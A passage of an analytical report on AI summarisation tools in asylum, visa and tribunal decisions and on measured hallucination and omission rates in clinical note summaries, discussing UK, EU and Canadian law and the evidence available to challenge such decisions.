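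The government's best reply is that the applicant can usually appeal. A judge of the First-tier Tribunal will consider his account afresh and may never see the summary. The barristers count a "robust appeals process" among the safeguards that could make the tools compatible with Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 prohibits returning people to torture and requires a rigorous assessment of the risk. But an appeal adds months of waiting and, according to a report in The Times that the barristers cite, costs around £4,000.

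Public bodies must also make reasonable inquiries before they act, which is known as the Tameside duty after a 1970s case. In the barristers' view, the Home Office has to measure how often the tools make errors, assess whether they affect the quality of decisions, whether they are biased and whether a simpler tool would do, and then keep monitoring them. For ACS, the department can point to its pilot and to the specialists' checks on live summaries. Its position is weaker for APS. The minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that testing of that tool had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

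The equality argument is harder to assess. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Home Office carried out an equality assessment for the pilot but in July 2025 declined to publish it, saying the tools were at an early stage. Open Rights Group's opinion concludes only that the barristers "cannot be satisfied" that the department has met the duty. That is fair, since the unpublished assessment may still be good. In its evaluation, the department found no difference in impact between groups but acknowledged that the ACS pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

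The Home Office has also refused to give details of the training data, which it describes as the property of the companies that created it. A court might not accept that reason. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty because it had never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's commercial confidentiality did not excuse the police.

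### The government's own Playbook

The AI Playbook for the UK Government, first published in February 2025, is guidance for departments rather than law. It tells them to ensure that "humans validate any high-risk decisions influenced by AI", to test tools before deployment and to check them regularly once they are live. It also tells central departments to describe their tools in a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The register has no entry for ACS or APS.

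According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed in 2026 that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place in 2024, before the Playbook was published. But the department rolled out both tools across the country after the Playbook's publication, so the timing explains only part of the lapse.

Failing to follow the Playbook is probably not unlawful in itself. The barristers think a court is unlikely, for now, to find that the Home Office has a direct duty to follow the whole document. They expect judges to use it as evidence of what a fair and reasonable department would do. Open Rights Group's opinion somewhat overstates how strict the guidance is, because it lists as "mandatory requirements" several passages that use "should" rather than "must".

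The Playbook comes closest to addressing what a caseworker has on screen when it requires departments to have processes "to validate output in situations with high impact or risk". A caseworker cannot validate a summary without its source, so she needs at least access to the transcript. But the Playbook does not specify how she should get it, so a transcript in another system would be enough.

### Accuracy and the right to correct a summary

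Data protection law gives applicants some rights without requiring them to show that the decision was wrong. Article 5 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate and the organization holding it to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct mistakes. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Article 16 of the UK GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected and, depending on the purpose of the processing, incomplete data completed.

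These rights very likely cover an ACS summary. In *YS* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, the EU's Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in a case officer's internal note were personal data, but the officer's legal analysis was not. An interview summary consists almost entirely of such facts.

A contradiction, such as "beaten" in the invented case, is easier to correct than an omission, because the summary plainly misstates the interview. For an omission, the applicant would have to argue that the gap makes the summary misleading, or ask the Home Office to complete it. The Home Office could reply that every summary is incomplete and that this one serves only to orient a caseworker. That would be a good answer if the applicant wanted every detail restored, but a much weaker one if he wanted to add a single line with the explanation of a date that may decide whether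 the caseworker believes him.

According to Open Rights Group's opinion, there "will be a breach" if ACS produces inaccurate summaries of personal data. That may be too strict, because the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, says in guidance on AI that a system does not have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the accuracy principle. How the department handles errors also matters. Its refusal to show applicants the summary counts against it, because they are the people most likely to find mistakes.

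The duty to tell applicants about the tool is less clear than the duty of accuracy. Article 13 requires an organization to explain the purposes for which it uses personal data. A notice that the Home Office uses interview answers to decide asylum claims might meet this requirement without mentioning AI. The barristers also rely on the general transparency requirement in Article 5, which is broader but leaves more room for dispute.

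An applicant who learns about the tool can ask for a copy of his summary under Article 15. The Home Office might then rely on the immigration exemption in the Data Protection Act, which lets it withhold information if disclosure would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. The barristers cannot foresee how the exemption could apply here, and it is hard to see how showing a man a summary of his own words would cause such prejudice. The department must also apply the exemption case by case, so it cannot use it to withhold information as a general policy. The applicant keeps his right to correction even if the exemption applies, but he can make little use of that right if he cannot see what needs correcting.

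### Whether reading only the summary is meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. It added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behavior). Ministers can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

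Articles 22B and 22C protect asylum applicants only if no caseworker is meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity, political opinions or sexuality, and most asylum claims depend on at least one of these. Such a decision needs either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. Article 22C gives people the right to receive information about a solely automated decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

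If a decision-maker refuses a claim after reading the summary but not the transcript, she has still weighed the facts in front of her, applied the law and written reasons. ACS gave her no score or recommendation, and as far as is publicly known it does not profile anyone. A court could well find her involvement meaningful on an ordinary reading of Article 22A.

The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI supports a stricter view. Under it, human reviewers should have the authority to depart from a system's recommendation, should weigh the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and should "consider all available input data". The input to ACS is the transcript, so a caseworker who read only the summary would not be doing the last of these. But the guidance was written with recommendations in mind. It also predates the 2025 Act, and the Commissioner placed it under review when the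 Act became law.

EU case law partly supports the guidance. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a loan. UK courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it. A summary can influence a decision just as much, but it does not indicate an outcome as a low score does.

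The rules on automated decisions probably don't apply to a caseworker who reads only the summary, unless she turns it into a refusal without any thought. The barristers don't argue that ACS decisions are solely automated. As they understand it, caseworkers still exercise independent judgment. The duty to consider all the material evidence is a better basis for a challenge, because it concerns what the caseworker read rather than whether she took part in the decision. An applicant would still have to prove what the caseworker read. Courts have faced this problem in cases about Canadian visa officers and British tribunal judges.

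### The EU AI Act and "preparatory" tasks

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with tools like ACS, though it does not govern decisions the Home Office makes in the UK. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assist public authorities in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, "including related assessments of the reliability of evidence". A tool can therefore be high-risk even if a person makes every decision.

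Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, an authority that uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that it does. An EU asylum office that used a high-risk summarizer would therefore have a clear statutory duty to tell applicants, which the Home Office refuses to do.

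All this depends on whether the tool is exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3). That provision exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One way to qualify is to perform only "a preparatory task" to the assessment. Recital 53, which explains the exemption, gives examples including "smart solutions for file handling", indexing, searching, text and speech processing, and translation of initial documents.

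A developer could reasonably argue from those words that a summarizing tool is exempt, because summarizing is a form of text processing, it happens before the assessment, and the caseworker still decides. Article 6(3) also provides that the exemption applies where "any" of its conditions is met, so a developer might argue that a preparatory tool needs no separate proof that it is harmless.

The rest of the recital makes that argument hard to sustain. It covers tasks that are "only preparatory", so that the output's possible impact on the later assessment is "very low". Under the recital, a system also has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of the decision. Indexing and searching lead a caseworker to the applicant's words, whereas a summary replaces them. If the summary leaves out the applicant's reason for changing a date, it has affected the substance of the caseworker's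 assessment of whether he is telling the truth.

Summaries of asylum interviews should therefore count as high-risk when caseworkers use them to decide claims. A summary used only to assign a file to the right team could reasonably be exempt. A tool that assessed the applicant's credibility from his answers might well be profiling him, and Article 6(3) never exempts a listed system that profiles people.

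The scheme's weakness is that classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do. A ministry that builds its own tool counts as the developer, so it makes the first assessment itself and must document it. It could describe the summary as a reading aid, classify the tool as preparatory, and then give caseworkers so little time that they read only the summary. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An example about case-file summaries would help settle how they should be classified, although only a court can give a binding answer.

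Authorities also have more time to comply with the Act's high-risk rules for uses such as asylum. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Johari (2026) argues that the delay does not suspend the procedural duties that come with non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to danger. Those duties already apply to any asylum authority that uses AI to build the factual record. This must be right, because the rule long predates the AI Act and does not depend on what kind of tool an authority uses.

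None of these texts clearly requires the source to appear beside the summary. Article 14 comes closest, since a caseworker can hardly interpret a summary correctly, or know when to disregard it, without being able to check it. In the Open Rights Group legal opinion, the barristers go further and propose technical measures that would make caseworkers view the source, show them where each summarized point comes from, and record each step. These are only recommendations, so an authority could still argue that it complies by keeping the transcript in a separate system and instructing caseworkers to read it.

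## Canadian visa officers and British tribunal judges

An instruction to read the file protects an applicant only if someone can later check whether the decision-maker followed it. Canada's Federal Court has dealt with this problem repeatedly since 2022, in challenges to decisions that visa officers made with a spreadsheet tool called Chinook. In Britain, judges have begun to use AI summaries, including the immigration judges who hear appeals against asylum refusals. An applicant whose caseworker relied on a faulty summary may therefore come before a judge who also used an AI summary to prepare.

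### What a visa officer sees in Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS), which spreads each application over several screens that can be slow to load. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, the department introduced Chinook in 2018 to show officers the same information in a single window. The tool runs in Microsoft Excel. IRCC says the tool uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, though it displays notes that other automated tools have added, for example that an applicant has other applications open.

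The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes Chinook in more detail. One module sorts facts about the applicant, such as age and marital status, into columns, and the officer can open the application documents while using it. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. The decision and the reasons go back to GCMS, where the department keeps them. Officers can also make working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". These notes do not go into GCMS, and the department deletes all of Chinook's own material every day.

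Chinook is therefore closer to an extract than to a generated summary. It does not reword the application, so it cannot turn "They did not beat me" into "beaten". But a row of accurate facts can still omit what the decision depends on. A study permit applicant must satisfy the officer that she will leave Canada when her studies end. Her best evidence may be a letter explaining why she wants the course, which does not fit in a column for age or occupation.

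IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the department measured efficiency gains of 18% to 30% in a December 2020 study of its offices abroad. It says that officers spend less time waiting for screens and review applications as thoroughly as before. A more doubtful MP told officials, in an exchange on openparliament.ca, that temporary residence applications took an average of 11 minutes to process and ran to between 100 and 150 pages. That is four to seven seconds a page. Many of the pages are probably forms and bank statements that an officer can skim, but 11 minutes leaves little time to read a long letter.

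### What the Federal Court said

Lawyers learned about Chinook through *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), a challenge to a refused study permit. An IRCC director described the tool in an affidavit and was then cross-examined about it, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. The tool's spreadsheets no longer existed, which raised the question of whether the official record of a case is complete without them. Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* reports that the court dismissed the challenge on other grounds and left that question open. The department had wanted a test case that would approve Chinook, but it never got that approval, according to Christian's *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (2022).

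The department did better the next year in the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). An Iranian businessman argued that AI had produced the refusal of his work permit. The judge held that an officer had made the decision and that the only issue was whether it was reasonable. Looking at the software instead, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He also accepted that AI had assembled the officer's input, although the department denies this. Prehar explains that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works.

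*Haghshenas* was an easy case for that approach because the officer's notes were specific. The officer wrote that the proposed salary for an engineer was below the provincial average and that the business plan allowed for an office but no warehouse, so someone had evidently read the plan. An applicant has a harder time when the notes are vague, because Canadian courts presume that an officer reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. In *Raja*, also in 2023, the applicant argued that Chinook had led to an inadequate assessment of his work permit application. The Federal Court upheld the refusal because he had no evidence connecting the tool to any error in his own case.

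The applicants who won challenged the reasons for the decision. The Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) concerned a woman who had left engineering to work in tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management. Her study plan said she intended to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer refused her in three stock sentences, calling the course redundant, too expensive and at a lower level than her earlier degrees. Nothing in them showed that the officer knew about the hotel. The judge thought the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the boxes that matched them, so that "the gist of Ms. Khosravi's application was lost". He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a tool that gave an officer "a truncated vision of the application" could well lead to an unreasonable decision. He had set aside another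 refusal in stock language, *Safarian*, that same week.

In *Mehrara*, the applicants asked the court to drop the presumption for all cases that officers process with Chinook. The judge refused, reasoning that officers would then have to list and analyze every piece of evidence. He added that applicants should not find the presumption hard to rebut when the evidence is important, because they can compare that evidence with the officer's reasons. The applicants won on such a comparison. Fatemah Mehrara had explained in detail how a management degree would help her run a production workshop like the one she lost during the pandemic, but the officer wrote that the degree did not show "a logical progression". The judge set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained this conclusion in light of her evidence.

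Her lawyers, however, proved nothing about how the officer had read the file. They estimated how much time the officer had for each application, but the government disputed the figure and the judge called their assumptions untested. They wanted the spreadsheet and the working notes, which the department had deleted. The judge decided that he did not need them, because everything in the spreadsheet except the working notes was also in GCMS, and passing thoughts are not reasons for a decision. But he said that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", because the missing material could be relevant in other cases.

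Other judges have ruled similarly. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes another challenge to Chinook that failed as speculation, and Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* cites *Luk* (2024), which held that using algorithms or AI is not unfair in itself. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude that an applicant must connect the tool to a particular error, not just object to it in general.

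These rulings would not apply directly to AI summaries of asylum interviews. Canadian courts expect only a low level of procedural fairness in visa cases, partly because applicants have no unqualified right to enter the country and can often apply again. The Federal Court in *Mehrara* also relied on the fact that Chinook, "in its current iteration", does not rework or characterize the evidence. A language model does both whenever it writes a summary. If an officer read such a summary and the department then deleted it, the court could not use the main file to reconstruct what she had read.

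### Copilot in the immigration tribunal

Immigration judges in the UK are officially allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to prepare for hearings and write decisions. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training materials encourage them to use it to outline cases, index the parties' bundles (the collected documents for a hearing), and summarise the bundles with a timeline of events. Copilot can also list the issues in dispute, and judges can use the list to fill in a decision template. They must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions.

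AI summaries are attractive to British tribunals because judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision, and the backlog of asylum appeals had reached 104,400, nearly double the figure a year earlier. EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges* put the immigration chamber's entire open caseload at 139,000.

The line between preparation and analysis is less clear than the instruction implies. The software must select what matters from both sides' documents to list the disputed issues. Suppose the list for the invented applicant includes "inconsistent date of shooting" but omits his explanation that he had confused the months. The judge would still do all the analysis herself, but she would start from an inconsistency he had already explained.

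Judges can also have Copilot check whether a draft decision has left any matters unaddressed. This could catch a judge's oversights if the software works from the documents themselves. Eastern Eye describes the check as running against "evidence and submission summaries", which could mean the evidence itself or only summaries of it. If Copilot compares the draft with a summary, it cannot detect a missing fact that the summary also left out, and the judge may be reassured when it reports no omissions.

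Barristers and AI specialists told the paper that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring for errors before the courts adopt them widely. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the tribunals, replied that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, plays no part in analyzing or weighing evidence, and followed the Ministry of Justice's principles for responsible AI. This does not really answer the objection. A judge can tell whether a tool has transcribed her own words correctly, but a bundle summary reaches her before she has formed a view, and possibly before she has read the bundle. The service may have been describing a different tool, since the justice secretary, David Lammy, had announced trials of transcription in February.

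The reply also does not cover how often the summaries are wrong or whether they give page references. Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot wanted page references but did not have them.

### The judiciary's guidance

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) updated its AI guidance in April of that year, replacing a version from December 2023. It covers judges, tribunal members, and the clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers who support them. Under the guidance, any use of AI must be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. The update also introduced Copilot Chat, a private tool that judges can use through their computer system, eJudiciary.

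Much of the case for Copilot concerns confidentiality. What judges type into it stays private as long as they are logged in to their official accounts. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports a ruling in which an Upper Tribunal panel recommended that lawyers use closed tools such as Copilot for summarizing, because these do not place information in the public domain. Confidentiality is a good reason to prefer Copilot to a public chatbot, but Copilot's summaries can leave out just as much.

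Judges and lawyers generally do not have to disclose that they have used AI. Under the guidance, as EIN quotes it, there is "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to its use" if they use AI responsibly, although this depends on context. A judge could therefore read an AI summary of a submission that a lawyer wrote from an AI summary of the evidence, and neither would have to tell the other.

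### A judge who disclosed his summaries

One judge, Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, chose to disclose his use of AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven appellants in a tax dispute worth about £15 million wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over more documents, and McNall granted their application in part. McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, calls the decision unremarkable except for its last part, which begins, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

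McNall said he had used AI mainly to summarize the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that the evaluation of the arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own. He noted that judges do not usually have to describe their preparatory work, but this was his first decision with AI and he thought it right to say what he had done. He cited a practice direction from the Senior President of Tribunals that encourages judges to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly.

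He also thought the case suitable because it was a discrete procedural matter without a hearing, the parties had set out their whole positions in writing, and he didn't have to hear evidence or assess anyone's honesty. Asylum appeals usually involve oral evidence and often depend on whether the judge believes the appellant, so *VP Evans* is weak support for summarizing asylum bundles.

McNall did not publish the summaries or describe how he had checked them. He said they were accurate, but a summary that contradicts nothing in its source can still leave out important points. The parties were well placed to find any omission, though, because they had written the five submissions he listed as considered and could compare his decision with their own arguments line by line.

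In the First-tier Tribunal decision, McNall was also careful about second-hand information. The appellants said that HMRC's formal statement of its case contained an assertion that conflicted with its own letters. McNall wrote that he had not seen the statement, and he made his criticism conditional on their description of it. Both sides had also told him about a related case, including extracts from a transcript and from a procedural decision. He refused to rely on any of this, partly because he did not know what the judges in that case had made of the evidence. A judge who was as careful with an AI summary would check anything that mattered against the source.

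### What each safeguard can prove

Disclosure can prove that a decision-maker used a tool. Canadian case notes already record this in a line saying that the officer processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+", but applicants may have to ask for the notes because the department need not send them with a refusal. The line did not help Mehrara's lawyers show what the officer had read. On how much an applicant is entitled to know about such technology, Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the court's answer as "not much at all".

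The barristers who advised Open Rights Group argue that asylum applicants are entitled to the AI summary itself. In a tribunal, disclosing the summary would let both sides point out missing facts before the judge decides, but it would not show whether the judge had read anything else.

Written reasons have been the most successful evidence so far, and applicants won *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* by relying on them. They show that an officer overlooked something more reliably than they show that she read the file. If she calls a course redundant without addressing a page that explains why it is not, a court can infer that she did not consider that page. But if she mentions the planned hotel, she may have learned about it from the study plan or from a summary of the plan. As AI summaries become more detailed, detailed reasons become weaker evidence that anyone opened the file, and they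 are weaker still when software drafts them.

Reasons are also poor evidence about small omissions. Officers do not have to mention every document, so a court will usually assume that an officer left out a minor fact for brevity. The applicant must then persuade the court that the fact was important. Mehrara could easily do that for her whole career plan, but a single sentence about a mistaken month might look trivial until someone explained what depended on it.

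Access records could fill part of this gap. A log showing that an officer never opened the study plan would be close to conclusive evidence that she had not read it, unless she had read it on paper or in another system. A log showing that she had it open for ten minutes would prove much less, because she might have been doing something else. On a side-by-side display the source opens automatically, so the log would have to record scrolling or clicks to be useful. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court objected to producing working notes because they record passing thoughts. That objection would not apply to an access log. Judges might still reasonably resist such logs, since losing parties could use them to dispute how a judge had spent her time.

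Keeping a copy of the summary is simpler and less intrusive. It would let a court or an appellant compare the summary with the source and see what was missing. Without a copy, the summary might be lost, because a language model may write a different one the next time. The copy cannot by itself show that the decision-maker relied on the summary, but an error that appears in both the summary and the reasons, and nowhere in the file, would be strong evidence that they did.

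A full rehearing, such as an asylum appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, can correct a decision without anyone having to prove what the first official did. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal needs permission and is limited to errors of law. The Canadian remedy is narrower because the Federal Court does not normally reweigh the evidence in a judicial review. Mehrara and Khosravi won the right to a new decision by another officer rather than permits, and that officer could process the file in Chinook again.

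## Measured errors in summaries of medical and care records

A court can set aside a decision because an officer overlooked one document, but measuring how often summaries will lead officials to overlook something requires comparing many summaries with their sources. The Home Office has published little about ACS beyond the share of summaries that failed its checks. Medical researchers have counted errors in more detail, often by having doctors compare summaries with their sources line by line.

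*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on AI medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies use different models, tasks and units. Some researchers report the share of sentences that contain an error, and others report the share of summaries that contain at least one.

### Two error rates

The hallucination rate starts from the summary:

> Hallucination rate = unsupported summary sentences ÷ all summary sentences

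The omission rate starts from the source:

> Omission rate = relevant source content missing from the summary ÷ all relevant source content

To measure the hallucination rate, a checker looks in the source for support for each sentence of the summary. To measure the omission rate, she has to read the whole source, decide what matters, and look for each important point in the summary. This takes longer and requires more judgment, which is probably one reason some evaluations don't measure omissions.

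In the invented asylum interview, both sentences of the summary contain something the applicant did not say ("beaten" and "killed"), so the hallucination rate is 100%. The omission rate is less clear. The summary omits his remark about May. It also omits "the same men", but it includes the rest of that sentence, so a checker who counts whole sentences might treat the sentence as covered.

### How doctors counted the errors

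In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. Most of the transcripts came from a public set of mock primary care appointments. The researchers produced 450 notes by running 18 experiments with 25 transcripts in each, usually changing the prompt or the processing steps. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes averaged 29.

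Fifty doctors were paid £5 per note to review the notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. The doctors labeled a sentence in the note a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They then labeled a sentence in the transcript an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note.

When the doctors checked a sentence in either document, their screen highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other. This was something like a side-by-side display with links both ways, and the doctors' only task was to judge every sentence. A doctor in a busy clinic would probably find fewer errors.

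| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labeled | 191 | 1,712 |
| Divided by | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The omission rate would be higher under the formula above, because Asgari and colleagues divide by every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. They do not report how many sentences were relevant, but if a third were, the rate would be about 10%.

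An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A larger share of hallucinations than omissions were major, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of individual errors, but the notes had so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Those totals matter more to a doctor deciding how to divide her checking time.

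Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicts something from the consultation, as "beaten" does in the invented case. The researchers found negations the most worrying, because a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, which often contains instructions to colleagues or the patient. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and 35% concerned medical history, medication, or family and social background.

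The researchers also graded the risk from major errors with a method used to certify medical devices. It combines the severity of the possible harm, from a minor injury to the deaths of several patients, with the likelihood of the error, which they based on its frequency in a batch of 25 notes. The grades are estimates, because nobody treated a patient on the basis of the notes. Two of the researchers scored the harm. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. The company had an interest in low scores, although it published some very poor results.

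The overall rates also do not describe any single product, because the 18 experiments included one in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that started from a deliberately bad note.

### Prompts that helped and one that hurt

One early prompt told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". A later prompt dropped that warning and instead told GPT-4 to include all important negations, preserve quantities, list medicines in a fixed format, and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74. A rule about negations might well have preserved a statement such as "They did not beat me then", but the comparison can't show which instruction helped, because the template for the note changed as well.

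In another series, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in set fields for each of the patient's problems. They also added similar style rules and limited the headings it could use. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor omissions from 130 to 54, while total hallucinations went from 4 to 3.

The absence of major omissions is encouraging, but the batch had only 25 notes. If 11% of notes had a major omission, about one in twenty batches of that size would still contain none. The researchers also compared prompts on the same transcripts they used to improve them, so the best prompts may do worse on new consultations.

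The notes got much worse when GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those facts. Compared with the "life or death" prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. This seems to conflict with *Gavel*, where collecting items piece by piece greatly improved the coverage of legal summaries. The difference may be that the legal researchers defined the items in advance, whereas GPT-4 chose its own facts and stripped them of context. For example, an entry such as "March, beating" would not show that the applicant was denying the beating.

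Clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. In the earlier comparison on simulated primary care records, clinicians omitted important information more often than GPT-4 did. Neither people nor models are reliably more complete, and the result seems to depend on the task.

### How a small rate adds up

A rate of 1.5% per sentence sounds low, but a summary has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* sentences has at least one is:

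> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 20-sentence summary with *p* at 1.5%, the chance of at least one unsupported sentence is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. Across ten such summaries, the chance rises to 95%. For the average note in the Asgari study, with 29 sentences and a rate of 1.47%, the formula gives about 35%.

This makes some published results look less contradictory. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination, and that only 33% had no hallucination, inaccuracy or omission. The texts and counting rules differed, but 42% of summaries is not so far from 35%, even though it looks dozens of times worse than 1.47%. The 22% failure rate for live ACS summaries is also a share of whole summaries, so it isn't comparable with a rate per sentence.

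The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A confusing transcript can cause several mistakes in the same note. One mistake can also lead to others, for example if the model confuses a patient with his brother and then describes the wrong man's symptoms and medication. Errors also depend on the prompt. The experiment that extracted facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, or 28%, although it contributed one note in 18.

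If errors cluster, they affect fewer summaries, with more errors in each. At an error rate of 1.5% per sentence, 20-sentence summaries contain an average of 0.3 errors. If every faulty summary had three errors, 10% of summaries would be faulty, rather than the 26% expected if errors were independent. Clustering also means that a reviewer who finds one mistake in a summary has reason to distrust the rest of it.

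Omissions add up in the same way. The 450 notes had 286 major omissions, which were unevenly distributed. One set of 25 notes had 61 of them and another had none, so a patient's risk depended heavily on which prompt the developers were using. If the omissions had fallen at random, they would have affected nearly half of the notes.

### Errors in a hospital system

The GPT-4 version in the Asgari study dates from June 2023. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer system, ChatEHR, in real use. ChatEHR is a chat tool inside the patient record system at Stanford Medicine, a group of hospitals and clinics in California. A user chooses the documents and period to load, then asks a question. The tool opened to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and summaries are their most frequent request.

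The researchers analyzed 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations over the next twelve weeks. On average, a summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which the researchers define as statements with no support in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradict the record. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none. A pilot in July had averaged slightly more, at 2.49 unsupported claims per summary.

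These figures are clear evidence that unsupported claims cluster in some summaries. If the claims were spread at random, at an average of 2.33 per summary, about 32% of summaries would have one or none, but the actual share was 50%. The other half must have averaged at least 3.7 each. Length may explain part of this, because a long summary has more room for errors.

ChatEHR's 2.33 can't be fairly compared with the lower figure of 0.4 hallucinated sentences per note in the Asgari study. A ChatEHR summary may cover years of records rather than one appointment. ChatEHR's figure also counts claims, and one sentence can contain several. Another AI model checked the ChatEHR summaries, while two doctors checked the notes in the Asgari study.

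For each piece of a summary, software retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they supported that piece. The model could count a true statement as unsupported if the software failed to retrieve the right passage, and it could also count a false statement as supported. The method is adapted from VeriFact, a checker whose developers had at least three clinicians label each of more than 13,000 statements, according to HLTH (2026). Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand but do not report how often doctors agreed with the AI judge on ChatEHR's summaries.

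The judge also had to count a fact as unsupported if a reader could only infer it from outside knowledge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticizes such strict rules because clinical reasoning involves inference, and an inference is not a fabrication. A doctor who sees insulin and high blood sugar in a record may reasonably expect the summary to mention diabetes. The strict rule is right for asylum interviews, though, because the caseworker's job is to draw inferences from what the applicant said. A summary that includes its own inferences presents guesses as the applicant's evidence.

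The errors in the pilot were mostly about the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. An asylum decision can also depend on the first three. The invented applicant's case, for example, depends on whether the shooting was in May or June and whether the same men came back.

Shah and colleagues' method checks only what a summary contains, not what it omits, so a summary could leave out a serious allergy and still score perfectly. The user's choice of records can also cause omissions. If a doctor loads only the past year's records, the summary can be faithful to every document loaded and still lack a diagnosis from five years ago.

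The same tool can find things that a person would have missed. One pilot user described a biopsy in which almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's record, which led specialists to a definite answer. An evaluation that counts only errors does not measure this benefit.

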